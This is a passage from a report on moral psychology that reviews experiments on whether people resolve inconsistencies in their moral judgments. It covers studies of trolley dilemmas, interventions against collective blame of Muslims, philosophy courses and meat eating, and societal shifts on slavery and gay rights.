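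The second experiment tested whether people revise their opinion of the principle only if they have to state it straight away. Of the 373 people who took the first part, 117 gave usable answers in both parts. Some rated the principle only in the evening. Horne and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that a random member of the control group would agree with the principle more than a random Transplant reader. If the dilemma made no difference, that chance would be 50 percent. In the evening it was about 80 percent among people who had also rated the principle in the morning, and 67 percent among people who had not.

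Horne and colleagues conclude that people revise the principle spontaneously when they consider the dilemma. They doubt that participants remembered the dilemma hours later, because people seldom recall an earlier problem while working on a similar one. But a dilemma about killing somebody for their organs is more memorable than most laboratory puzzles, and some participants may have noticed the conflict only in the evening. People who lowered their rating in the morning may also have become more attached to their new opinion by expressing it. The evening ratings of the two Transplant groups did not differ reliably, but with 36 people in one and 26 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

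People gave up the principle and kept their verdict about the case, which was the right choice if one should keep whatever one is surest of. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, without challenging them in between. Only 30 percent changed their rating of Transplant at all, compared with about half for each of the other five dilemmas.

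Still, the experiment could only detect changes in participants' support for the principle, because Horne and colleagues never asked anyone to judge Transplant a second time. Some participants may also have become a little less sure that the killing was wrong.

The participants may not have given up much, either. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people might not have been thinking of killing when they agreed to "whatever means necessary". The dilemma would have shown these people what the sentence covered, but they may never have believed the principle in its full strength, so revising their answer did not necessarily mean changing a moral conviction. Benson suspected something similar of Laches, whose opinions about courage were vague until Socrates asked about them.

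### Two cases side by side

Horne and colleagues left people to notice the conflict themselves. In joint evaluation, researchers make it easier to see by presenting both options at once. Suppose one job pays you and similar candidates $75,000 each, while another pays you $85,000 and similar candidates $95,000. People who see the offers one at a time tend to prefer the fair one, but people who see them together tend to prefer the higher salary. Someone who sees only the second offer can easily tell that it is unfair but has trouble judging whether $85,000 is a lot.

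*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to two trolley cases. Divert is a version of Switch. In Drop, flipping a switch drops a person off a footbridge into the path of the train. Neither case requires touching the victim, so physical contact cannot explain why people judge Drop more harshly.

Any of three principles could settle the two cases. Always saving the most lives requires flipping the switch in both. Never actively causing harm rules it out in both. Never harming somebody as a means allows diverting the train, because the person on the side track dies only as a side effect, but forbids dropping the person in the other case. This last principle, a form of the doctrine of double effect, fits the verdicts most people give when they see the cases separately.

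When participants considered the cases together, they tended to reject the combination of approving of Divert and condemning Drop. Some moved towards acting in both cases and others towards acting in neither. Comparing the cases therefore made people more consistent but increased the disagreement between them. Two people who began with the same combination of judgments could end up disagreeing about both cases.

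It is less clear that the participants had corrected a mistake. Barak-Corren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which most people could not explain why they judged two such cases differently. People who compare the cases and can't explain the difference may decide that there isn't one. But many philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect, and if the doctrine is right, the participants' original verdicts were correct and they changed one of them to a wrong one. Anyone who uses comparison to expose a prejudice therefore also risks leading people to give up a sound distinction that they struggle to explain.

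### A second chance to answer

The most direct test is to have people judge pairs of similar cases and then judge the same cases again. *Fallible but improvable*, a conference paper, reports a pilot with 148 people, a further exploratory study with 451, and a main experiment with 1,313. In the first round of the main experiment, participants answered 62 percent of the pairs inconsistently.

For the second round, the researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group judged the cases on separate screens again. Another judged both cases of each pair on one screen. The third also judged the pairs together, but first looked at their own earlier answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

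Across all three groups, participants brought their answers closer together in 63 percent of the pairs they had first answered inconsistently, and removed the gap completely in 46 percent. They left 30 percent of these pairs unchanged and moved their answers further apart in 7 percent.

People may have been less thoughtful than these percentages suggest. Suppose a participant has no settled opinion about either case in a pair and answers 3 or 4 on the six-point scale at random every time. Half of this person's pairs will be inconsistent in the first round, and half of those will become consistent in the second round by chance, a slightly higher share than among the real participants. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select extreme results that are partly due to chance, the next results are usually less extreme.

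Real people are not that random, but their moral judgments do waver. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge the same dilemmas twice, a week apart, 49 percent of the ratings changed and 14 percent crossed the midpoint. In *Fallible but improvable*, the two answers in an inconsistent pair differed by only about 1.7 points on average, so a little wavering could close many of the gaps.

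The random participant would also become inconsistent on half of the pairs they had answered consistently in the first round, and so would be no more consistent overall. The percentages above exclude all initially consistent pairs, but the researchers' inconsistency score includes them because it adds up the gaps in all five pairs. The score ranges from 0, for someone who answers every pair consistently, to 25. The average fell from 5.16 to 3.16, which regression to the mean in individual pairs would not produce.

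| | Separate screens again | Both cases on one screen | One screen, after a consistency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per participant | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became less so | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
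| Inconsistent pairs that did not change | 37% | 25% | 29% |

The group that used separate screens both times shows how much people improve just by answering again. Some may have remembered the first case when they reached the second and adjusted their answer. Others may have read more carefully, or got used to the scale, and so answered less erratically. Only the first of these explanations is consistency reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate it from the others.

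Comparing this group with the one that saw both cases on one screen is more informative. Both groups had a second chance, and their average first-round scores were almost identical. Seeing the cases together increased the average reduction from 23 to 38 percent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Regression to the mean cannot explain it either, since it should have affected both groups about equally. The effect is fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations, because individuals varied so much. Many people in both groups became no more consistent, and some became less so.

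The prompt seems to have added little. People's scores fell by an average of 48 percent with it and 38 percent without it, but a difference at least that large would turn up about 7 percent of the time even if the prompt did nothing (p = .069), and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. These figures are averages of each person's own percentage, so people who started with low scores have a large influence on them. The average scores in the first two rows of the table fell by 46 percent with the prompt and 42 percent without it, which suggests only a small benefit. In the last three rows, people who received the prompt resolved almost exactly the same share of their inconsistent pairs as people who did not. A modest benefit is still possible.

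That result is some evidence that participants were not matching their answers mainly to please the researchers. Seeing two similar cases on one screen might make them guess that the researchers want matching answers, but a question about whether their earlier answers were consistent is a much more obvious hint. If they were mainly trying to please the researchers, that question should have made a clear difference.

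### Recognising an inconsistency and removing it

In Campbell and Kumar's model, people notice a conflict before they resolve it. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* who acknowledged an inconsistency were indeed more likely to reduce it. But some acknowledged an inconsistency without reducing it, and others reduced one they had not acknowledged.

The model allows for people who recognise an inconsistency and leave it alone. But they limit how much it can explain, since some of these participants did not want consistency enough to change an answer on a screen.

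The people who reduced an inconsistency without admitting to it are harder to interpret. They may have noticed it and been embarrassed to say so. They may have corrected themselves without thinking about consistency, because reading about one case made them feel differently about the other. In that case, the cause could be something like the transfer of attention that Wiegmann and Waldmann describe. Or they may just have wavered and happened to become more consistent.

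The inconsistency score also does not show which answer changed. Someone who first condemned one action and approved of an equivalent one could reach a perfect score by condemning both, approving of both, or giving both the same middling answer. Participants in the study by Barak-Corren and colleagues moved in each of the first two directions, so those in the later experiment may not all have moved the same way.

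The score also can't show whether people became better at spotting equivalent cases. The researchers regarded every pair they scored as morally equivalent, so more similar answers always counted as an improvement. The same reduction would appear if putting two cases on one screen made people answer them alike whatever the cases were. One could test this by adding pairs that nearly everyone agrees are different, such as breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch and breaking the same promise to take an injured stranger to hospital. People reasoning well about consistency would give more similar answers to the equivalent pairs but still answer the others differently.

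Even so, this is the best evidence that ordinary people make their moral judgments more consistent when they get the opportunity. Participants did so without arguments, new facts or a philosopher to guide them. But they made these changes within one short online session, and other kinds of study are needed to establish whether such changes last.

### Other people's inconsistencies

Everyone in that experiment examined their own answers, but Luptáková and colleagues found that people notice inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own. In the first of their two experiments, the same was true of non-moral judgments, so a wish to believe in one's own moral integrity cannot be the whole explanation.

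The second experiment tested three possible reasons. One was motivated reasoning, in which people overlook their own inconsistencies because they would rather not find any. Psychologists have argued that people do this less when they have to account for their judgments. The researchers therefore varied whether participants would have to account for theirs, and it made no difference. Either motivated reasoning was not the cause, or people could not control it even when they expected to answer for their judgments.

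Another possibility was that people simply put less work into checking themselves, but the time they spent explained little of the difference.

The remaining explanation was that people have limited insight into how others think. A man who eats pork may treat dogs differently because he sincerely believes that humans have special duties to them. A stranger who reads only his two verdicts doesn't know this reason and may wrongly call him inconsistent. If this happened often, outsiders would be worse at recognising good distinctions rather than better at finding inconsistencies. The researchers reasoned that people who lacked insight into somebody's thinking would be less confident in their assessments, and found no support for this explanation. However, confidence is a rather indirect measure, since people can feel sure about someone they have misunderstood.

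Alex Voorhoeve and his colleagues think people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views, according to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025). They think the search for consistency is best treated as a social activity, even for someone concerned only with their own beliefs. This is sensible advice, particularly as making people accountable did not improve their self-examination. The other person should probably ask about the reasons behind the judgments before calling them inconsistent, since those reasons may reveal a difference between the cases that the verdicts alone do not.

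The experiments measured whether people notice inconsistencies in others, not whether those others change their minds when told. A questioner may be most useful for supplying the second case. Marius asked his mother about a family in Oslo without accusing her of anything. His question put two cases in front of her at once, much as the single screen did for the participants in *Fallible but improvable*. Neither experiment tested whether she would have been as quick to reconsider if he had told her outright that she was being inconsistent.

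## Do the changes last, and do they reach firm convictions and conduct?

Horne and colleagues followed their participants for about six hours, and the participants in *Fallible but improvable* reconsidered their answers within a single session. Most of the cases were also imaginary, so changing a rating had no practical consequences. Prejudice and diet are harder tests, because people hold views about both for years and act on them.

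### Blaming a whole group for one attacker

Many people hold Muslims in general responsible for attacks by Muslim extremists, but few hold white people in general responsible for attacks by white supremacists. *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018) tested whether pointing out this double standard reduces blame of Muslims in general.

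They first surveyed 193 non-Muslim Americans in the weeks after the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people. Participants rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the attacks on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 36. Those who blamed Muslims more also felt colder towards them and were more willing to sign petitions against them, such as one to keep Muslim refugees out of the country.

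The researchers then ran an "interventions tournament" in which they assigned 1,765 people to watch one of eight short videos that might reduce blame, a video hostile to Islam, or no video. Only one of the eight videos clearly reduced blame. In it, the Muslim American activist Linda Sarsour says that people blame all Muslims for terror attacks but do not blame all Christians for Christian extremists. A talk about the diversity of Muslim life, a satirical news segment, and a film about an imam's loving marriage had no reliable effect.

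Sarsour's video could easily have won the eight-video contest by luck, so the researchers tested it again on a new sample and got almost the same result. A separate group of ordinary Americans who watched the video predicted that it would have no effect.

Still, the tournament doesn't show that arguments about consistency work best. Average blame was 21 among people who watched the Sarsour video and 23 among those who watched either of two other videos, one about surveys in which Muslims abroad spoke well of Americans and one about Americans being kind to Muslims. A gap this small could be chance.

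A video also contains much besides its argument. Bruneau and colleagues therefore designed an activity that consists almost entirely of questions:

1. Participants read about three attacks by white men who acted in the name of their white identity. One was Dylann Roof, who killed nine Black churchgoers in 2015.
2. They rate how responsible they themselves are for each attack, and how responsible White Americans are. The average answer to both questions was about 10 out of 100.
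3. They read about individual Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, and rate how responsible each is for an attack by Muslim extremists. The average answer was about 9.
4. They rate how responsible Muslims in general are for the Paris attacks.

A second experiment used a slightly different version, which also asked whether mainstream Christians were responsible for the Ku Klux Klan.

| | People compared | Average blame without the challenge | Average blame after it | Difference in standard deviations |
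|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsour video, tournament | 350 | 30 | 21 | 0.29 |
| Sarsour video, repeated | 389 | 30 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Activity, first experiment | 305 | 35 | 18 | 0.47 |
| Activity, second experiment | 392 | 34 | 12 | 0.78 |

In Campbell and Kumar's terms, White Americans are the base case and Muslims are the target case. Participants could also have become consistent by blaming White Americans for Roof's actions, but the activity makes this unlikely because they say White Americans are hardly responsible before they reach the question about Muslims.

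Nobody had asked these participants about Muslims in general beforehand, so they had no earlier answer to take back. The activity may have shaped an opinion they were still forming, as reading Push first shapes people's opinion of Switch. Some people may also have kept the slider near zero out of habit. The questions about Ahmad and the others may also have worked by reminding people that "Muslims in general" are mostly people like bank tellers.

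Habit with the slider cannot explain all the results, because the activity also affected answers on other scales. In the first experiment, support for anti-Muslim policies, such as a ban on new mosques, averaged 3.9 out of 7 without the activity and 3.4 after it. Participants could also sign six petitions against Muslims or sign opposing ones, and the activity moved the average person by about three quarters of a signature. These effects were roughly half the size of the effect on blame, and chance alone would produce differences that large 3 or 4 percent of the time.

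Feelings changed less than blame did. Dislike of Muslims did not fall reliably in the first experiment and fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the second. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, distinguish a cool judgment that someone is blameworthy from blame itself, which they regard as a hostile attitude that typically includes anger or disgust. Asking how much responsibility Muslims bear mainly measures the cool judgment. Someone could lower that rating to 10 and still feel uneasy when a mosque opens nearby.

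Correcting people's facts did less to reduce blame than the comparison with white attackers. One group guessed, on average, that Muslims had committed 39 percent of recent terror attacks in Europe. After the researchers told them that the true figure was under 2 percent, their average blame was still 37. But this group's views on policies and petitions did not differ reliably from those of people who made the comparison.

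### A month and a year later

The American experiments measured effects only immediately after the intervention. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) followed people in Spain for a year in a preregistered study, *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*. Reynolds (2019) describes the procedure in *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*. White Spanish participants read about three attacks by white Europeans, including Anders Breivik's in Norway, and rated their own responsibility and that of white Europeans as a group. They then read about an attack in France and about a Muslim woman who owned a bakery there, and rated how responsible she and people like her were for the attack.

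Afterwards, their average rating of how much Muslims in general were to blame for the 2016 Brussels bombing was 16 out of 100, compared with about 44 in a control group. Thirty days later, they still blamed Muslims significantly less than the control group did.

The evidence that the effects last a full year is weaker. Bruneau and colleagues report that they did, but Reynolds describes the difference in blame at one year as only a trend in the same direction.

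Between the first two rounds of questions, Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain. People who had done the activity also blamed Muslims in general less for this attack, and were less hostile towards them. This is stronger evidence than a low rating for Brussels a month later, which participants might have given because they remembered their earlier answer. They had no earlier answer about the new attack to remember, and it happened in their own country.

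Surprisingly, an activity that takes about a minute still had an effect a month later, possibly because people can easily repeat the comparison themselves. When the next attack happens, they may remember Breivik and ask whether they blamed every white European for what he did.

The effect was strongest among people who scored high on preference for consistency, a personality trait. This is probably the best evidence that participants were reasoning about consistency, because it is hard to see why these people would respond most if the activity worked only by arousing sympathy for a baker. It isn't conclusive, because they may also read more carefully or be more reluctant to contradict an answer they have just given. The result also suggests that Haidt's "comfortably dumbfounded" participants would change less.

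Bruneau and colleagues found similar benefits in a second study. But most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, and all of it concerns one prejudice. Bruneau and colleagues suggested testing the approach on blame directed at African Americans and at the Roma in Europe.

### Another tournament

*Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention* (Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri, 2023) compared ten ways of reducing hostility to Muslims among 2,349 Americans. In one activity, which was about praise instead of blame, participants read about three good deeds by groups of Muslims and rated how far these reflected on Muslims in general, then did the same for three good deeds by groups of Christians. Someone who gives Christians more credit than Muslims for similar deeds has a double standard.

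The praise activity had reduced hostility in an earlier study by Gallardo and others. This time it had almost no effect on how much people dehumanised Muslims, for example by rating them as less evolved than Christians (0.03 standard deviations), or on support for anti-Muslim policies (0.02). With just over 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The blame activity's effects on similar measures were about that size, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit as large as Bruneau and colleagues found. But it shows that highlighting a double standard doesn't reliably produce a visible change.

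The order of the questions may have mattered. In the praise activity, people answer the question about Muslims, the target case, before the one about the base case, whereas in the blame activity they commit themselves on the base case first.

The most successful entry was a three-minute video that contained no argument. It showed young Muslims reading out and laughing at hateful comments that people had posted about a fire at a Muslim preschool. The video reduced dehumanisation by 0.25 standard deviations and support for anti-Muslim policies by 0.23. When 313 of the 428 people in the video and control groups answered again a month later, the differences were only 0.10 and 0.01, and neither was statistically reliable. Gallardo and colleagues note that the effects of most short interventions fade like this. The Spanish result is therefore unusual, and a replication by other researchers would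 be especially valuable.

These results also complicate a conclusion Bruneau drew from his own work. In *Reaching the Heart by Changing the Mind*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he writes that his attempts to arouse empathy had "all crashed and burned", and that the best way to change someone's heart may be to change their mind first. In the later tournament, the videos that relied on logic or statistics failed, and those meant to arouse empathy failed again. People laughed along with the young Muslims and thought better of them, at least for a while.

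### Defensive responses

The last section left open whether Marius's mother would have reconsidered as quickly if he had accused her of inconsistency. Two videos in the 2018 tournament offer a little evidence, because both exposed a double standard in a confrontational way and neither reliably reduced blame. In one, a scholar of Islam tells television hosts that they are treating all Muslim countries as the same. In the other, people in the street react to intolerant passages from what they think is the Quran, then learn that the passages come from the Bible.

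Bruneau and colleagues suspect that the public shaming made viewers defensive. Sarsour, by contrast, attributes the double standard to people in general, not to her interviewer. The activity accuses nobody, and lets people avoid the inconsistency before they express it. The researchers predict that the activity would work less well if people first had to state how much they blamed Muslims, because they might then feel trapped. This is plausible, and would help explain why so many of the people Socrates refuted in public got angry. But the videos differed in many other ways, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the failures.

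Psychologists have also studied hypocrisy induction, which makes people uncomfortable on purpose. A person speaks up for a good practice, then recalls occasions when they failed to follow it. This creates a conflict between belief and action, like that of the pork buyer who condemns factory farming but keeps buying its pork. Bruneau and colleagues cite experiments in which hypocrisy induction increased condom use, recycling and respect for traffic laws. Few of the experiments on pairs of cases measured conduct.

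Hypocrisy induction can also backfire. In one experiment that Bruneau and colleagues cite, people who supported saving water used less after remembering times they had wasted it, but in another, people resolved the same conflict by deciding that water rationing was not so important.

Both responses restore consistency, and which one a person chooses may depend partly on how much effort or sacrifice it takes. Thinking less of rationing takes no effort, unlike using less water every day. Most people give up very little by blaming Muslims less, so that is the easy way to resolve that inconsistency, as Bruneau says in an interview that Reynolds quotes. Pork buyers who condemn pork have to give up bacon, but they can avoid this by deciding that pigs are less sensitive than dogs. A consistency challenge about meat therefore gives people a stronger motive to find a difference between the cases,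 whether or not a good one exists.

The usual explanation of hypocrisy induction is cognitive dissonance, but people might also change their behaviour simply because someone has reminded them of a standard they already accept. The large replication by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues cast some doubt on dissonance theory, but it used a different procedure, so it does not show that hypocrisy induction fails.

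Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, had tried something similar with values in the late 1960s. He asked students to rank a list of values, then showed them that students at their university tended to rank freedom far above equality. He suggested that these students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Rokeach reported that students who went through this ranked equality higher over a year later, and that they responded more often than a control group when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, invited them to join.

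If these results are sound, they are among the strongest signs that exposing an inconsistency can have lasting effects on conduct. But Rokeach also told the students what their rankings meant. Ranking freedom above equality is not a contradiction, and a student who did so could still have valued everyone's freedom equally. Some students may have been responding to an authority's evident disapproval rather than noticing an inconsistency by their own standards.

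### A semester of moral philosophy

A university course can give people months to think about a challenge. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students who took an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton University and 62 who did not. At the start and end of the semester, students used a seven-point scale to rate how right or wrong various practices were. The analysis covered twelve controversies, including eating meat, abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

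Some of the class discussions used challenges discussed earlier in this report. The reading on meat included Norcross's paper about Fred and his puppies, and the reading on luxuries included Singer's argument about the drowning child. Students also read opposing arguments.

On average, the philosophy students' ratings changed by a modest 0.26 points more than the other students' did. The philosophy students were also more likely to cross the midpoint of the scale, from thinking a practice acceptable to thinking it wrong or the reverse. The comparison with other students matters because ratings fluctuate anyway, and the analysis counted changes in either direction.

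Students chose the course rather than being randomly assigned to it, so they may have been more willing than others to change their minds. But Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups at the start in moral views or in traits such as open-mindedness. They also asked about seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course ran out of time to cover, and opinions on those did not change. This suggests that students responded to what they discussed and had not simply become more willing to change their minds in general.

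Views on eating meat and buying luxuries changed most. Students had largely agreed about both at the start and agreed less by the end, so they were probably not just copying each other. Views on abortion barely changed. Oktar and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people may treat some values as protected and refuse to weigh them against anything else. Many people also have firm convictions about abortion, in the sense used here, while a student who eats meat may never have thought much about whether it is wrong. If so, the course mostly changed opinions that students had not yet had to defend. But the study did not measure moral conviction directly, and some ratings started so close to the end of the scale that they had little room to change.

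### Less intuition or more deliberation?

Oktar and colleagues also asked students how much they had based their judgment of each controversy on intuition or emotion, how much on deliberation or analysis, and how confident they were. Compared with the other students, those who took philosophy came to rely less on intuition and more on deliberation, and became more confident.

Only the drop in reliance on intuition was associated with changes of view. Students who came to rely more on deliberation became surer of their opinions but were no more likely to change them. On average, the students were more confident in their views after a semester of testing them, although on Benson's reading of Socrates such testing should leave people less confident.

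The largest changes came from students who had relied heavily on intuition at first and hardly at all by the end. These results do not quite fit Haidt's view or its opposite. If people only invent reasons for their intuitions, those who rely most on intuition should be the hardest to move. Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments can change moral views mainly by giving people grounds to doubt their intuitions.

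That would be a problem for Campbell and Kumar's model, in which people use intuitions to test whether a difference between cases matters. A student who stops trusting gut reactions altogether cannot use horror at Fred to learn anything about pigs. But the ratings could also fall because a student distrusts one intuition that conflicts with another. Someone who discovers that "eating pork is fine" conflicts with "tormenting puppies is wrong" has a reason to rely less on the first while still trusting the second.

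The link between intuition and change was also weak, as each one-point drop in reliance on intuition went with only 0.04 points of additional change in view. The philosophy students' reliance on intuition fell by 0.23 points more than the other students', which would account for about 0.01 of the 0.26-point difference between the groups. The true share may well be larger, because people are not very accurate about how they reach their judgments, and the link was stronger among the philosophy students. Even so, most of the course's effect seems to come from something else.

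Researchers ran one experiment to test whether doubting intuition is what changes minds. They asked half of the philosophy students to reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgment, and the other half to reflect on that week's material. Reflecting on intuition made little difference. The exercise may have been too weak, or the study too small to detect its effect, but the result is not encouraging for the idea.

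### From opinions to lunch

A student who comes to think that eating meat is wrong may intend to stop and still order a burger. Oktar and colleagues measured only what students said. Signing an online petition, as in the study of collective blame, is a form of conduct, but it takes seconds and requires no sacrifice.

Food purchases are a better test. Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer studied students who took a class on the ethics of eating animals. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of these students' meal-plan spending, and they showed no sign of returning to old habits in the two months for which the researchers had data.

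A fall of seven percentage points is about one seventh of what the students had been spending on meat. One student in seven might have given up meat, or everyone might have eaten slightly less. Some may have bought meat off campus instead. But the figures come from purchases rather than students' own reports, so they are better evidence about conduct than a questionnaire would be.

The class probably did more than show students an inconsistency. Teaching about the ethics of meat usually includes facts about farms, and a student can give up pork because of those facts without comparing pigs with dogs. The study shows that moral teaching can affect what people eat for at least a couple of months, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from consistency reasoning.

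### Changes that nobody prompted

Moral judgments also change without any challenge, as they did when people judged the same dilemmas a week apart. Rehren (2020) found that judgments about killing one person to save others were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on more general moral concerns, even though such dilemmas are unfamiliar.

Rehren also found that reasons could not easily explain the changes that did occur. This fits Haidt's claim that reasoning is rarely the direct cause of moral judgments. But between the two occasions, nobody had given the participants an argument or a troubling comparison, so we would not expect reasons to have caused many changes. People may seldom change their minds because of reasons in an ordinary week but still do so when a friend asks them about dogs and pigs.

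People's moral answers also vary from day to day, which makes it hard for the friend to tell whether a challenge has worked. If the pork buyer says a week later that pork is wrong, the friend's question may have persuaded them, or they may just have answered differently that day. Unlike the Spanish researchers, the friend has no control group, and would learn more by asking again in a few months and checking whether the buyer still buys pork.

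## Has consistency reasoning changed the morals of whole societies?

In *A Better Ape* (2022), a book about the evolution of morality, Kumar and Campbell argue that consistency reasoning helped to end slavery in Britain and to make Americans more accepting of gay people. The book's main claim about progress, which Rehren and Blunden quote, is that when people form accurate beliefs about the world and each other, they tend to revise their moral feelings and norms in ways that lead "rationally toward greater inclusivity and equality". A society becomes more inclusive when its members extend moral concern to people they once treated as outsiders, and more equal when some groups stop dominating others.

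Accurate beliefs matter because consistency alone does not determine which judgment to revise. People often defend treating two groups differently by citing a supposed difference, such as that women cannot do demanding jobs or that poor people are lazy. They lose that defence if they learn that the difference does not exist. They may also learn how much harm a group suffers, which makes its treatment harder to accept. Kumar and Campbell add that people need institutions and surroundings where they can reason together.

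### How Americans came to accept gay people

*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) examines one of the book's cases in detail. It starts from Pew Research Center surveys, in which the share of American adults who opposed same-sex marriage fell from 57 percent in 2001 to 31 percent in 2019. Support rose in every group.

| Percentage in favour of same-sex marriage | 2001 | 2019 |
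|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35 | 61 |
| Democrats | 45 | 75 |
| Republicans | 23 | 44 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 13 | 29 |
| Millennials | 51 | 74 |
| Generation X | 49 | 58 |
| Baby Boomers | 32 | 51 |
| Silent Generation | 21 | 45 |

Many people must have changed their minds, because support rose by 9 to 24 points within each generation, compared with 26 points among adults as a whole. If tolerant young people had only replaced their intolerant elders, support within each generation would have stayed about the same.

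Kumar and colleagues explain this partly by two unusual features of sexual orientation. People can conceal it, and it is spread roughly evenly across families of every religion and political party. A conservative father may therefore love his daughter for twenty years before he learns she is gay. Racial prejudice, by contrast, often prevents a friendship from starting. Sexist men know many women, but they see them through their prejudice from the beginning.

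Once the father knows his daughter is gay, he starts to notice and mind how other people treat her. He now accepts one gay person while still condemning gay people in general. *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, May's commentary on the book, sets out three ways to resolve this inconsistency. The father can reject his daughter too, accept all gay people, or find a morally relevant difference between her and the rest. His love for her makes rejecting her very hard. In Campbell and Kumar's terms, she is the base case and gay strangers are the target case.

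Some parents do reject their children. Others look for a difference between their child and other gay people, which Kumar and colleagues call subtyping. The father might decide that his daughter acts out of love while other gay people act on "deviant" impulses. Or he might accept only gay people who resemble her, such as those in conventional couples. Kumar and colleagues suggest subtyping may help explain why gay people who are white, well off and conventional have gained the most acceptance. Getting to know a wider variety of gay people would make such distinctions harder to maintain.

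All this requires gay people to live openly, and until the late 1960s few could do so safely. Gay communities then grew up in large cities, and in the 1980s the AIDS epidemic forced many men to tell their families. Anti-gay attitudes later declined more in states with higher rates of HIV and AIDS. That fits the account, though those states probably also had larger gay communities, which could have changed attitudes without the epidemic. As more people came out, their friends and relatives became more accepting, which made it easier for others to come out.

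Consistency reasoning is only part of this explanation. Kumar and colleagues also think that many Americans came to believe gay people are "born this way", and so concluded that nobody should blame them for something they did not choose. A person can reach this conclusion from a general principle about blame, without comparing two cases. Kumar and colleagues add that the "born this way" belief may be partly false, since culture may also shape sexual orientation. If so, some of the progress came from a mistake, which fits poorly with the book's emphasis on accurate beliefs. Many younger people grew up with openly gay friends and never formed the prejudice, so they had no inconsistency to resolve.

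### Slavery and factory farming

*Precis of A Better Ape* (Kumar and Campbell, 2023) tells a similar story about Britain, which abolished chattel slavery in 1834 after roughly fifty years of public debate. Many white Britons at first believed that Africans were less intelligent and had worse characters than white people. Eyewitness reports and former slaves' speeches at public meetings undermined these beliefs. People who already thought it wrong to own a white person could then find no relevant difference that made it acceptable to own an African.

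In a review of *A Better Ape* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Louise Antony criticizes the book's treatment of slavery. She points out that American slaveholders had close and often intimate contact with the people they enslaved, yet slavery thrived for generations. Kumar and Campbell answer that living close together is not enough to reduce prejudice while one group holds all the positions of authority. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because wherever contact fails to reduce prejudice, one can usually find some other way the groups were still separate.

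Antony also thinks the book neglects politics, war and the resistance of enslaved people. Lincoln did not campaign on abolition, and he issued the Emancipation Proclamation as a tactic of war. Some enslaved people won their freedom by arguing from principle. In 1781, Elizabeth Freeman won hers in court by arguing that slavery was inconsistent with the new Massachusetts constitution. Her lawsuit was also a consistency challenge, but it set a principle against a practice instead of comparing two cases, and it had to persuade only a court.

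Kumar and Campbell count factory farming as moral regress, even though millions of people who eat its products love a dog or a cat. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* (2023), Joshua May and Kumar argue that affection for pets can prompt people to ask whether pigs and chickens deserve better. But they also cite experiments in which pointing out such inconsistencies barely changed attitudes to meat. In another study they describe, students who had just eaten beef jerky, rather than cashews, judged cows slightly less deserving of moral consideration. Over half of Americans falsely believe that most farmed animals are treated well.

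May and Kumar think that people also learn what is acceptable by watching what others do. A shopper whose parents, friends and doctor all eat meat has some reason to suspect that the argument against eating it is wrong. May and Kumar conclude that moral arguments produce lasting change only when people also see others around them changing.

The father condemns a group that includes his own daughter, so he has to invent a reason for treating her as an exception. The pork buyer has a ready excuse for treating a dog differently, because dogs and pigs are different species. Pigs also cannot describe their lives at public meetings the way former slaves did.

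### Many reasoners or a few

Rehren and Blunden distinguish two ways in which reasoning could change a society's morals. Reasoning is a direct cause if so many people reason their way to a new view that the society's morals change as a result. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do so and the view then spreads by other means, such as prestige, legal or economic pressure, or conformity. If millions of parents think about their gay children as the father did, reasoning is a direct cause. Freeman's lawsuit is closer to an indirect one, since a court can change how people live without first changing their views.

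The same could be true of same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court legalised it throughout the United States in 2015, and some former opponents may have changed their minds because it was now the law and their neighbours seemed to accept it. Reasoning would still have mattered a great deal if it persuaded the judges, or the activists who brought the case.

Kumar and Campbell's model is about direct causes and excludes the influence of prestigious figures. They argue that change through reasoning lasts longer because people understand the reasons for their new views. Recent data on anti-gay bias are relevant to whether such change lasts. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, a 2026 working paper, reports that Americans' implicit (more automatic and less controlled) anti-gay bias fell by 64 percent between 2007 and 2020, but that bias rose from 2021 to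 2024. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, quote the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel, who put the rise in anti-gay bias at around 10 percent in four years.

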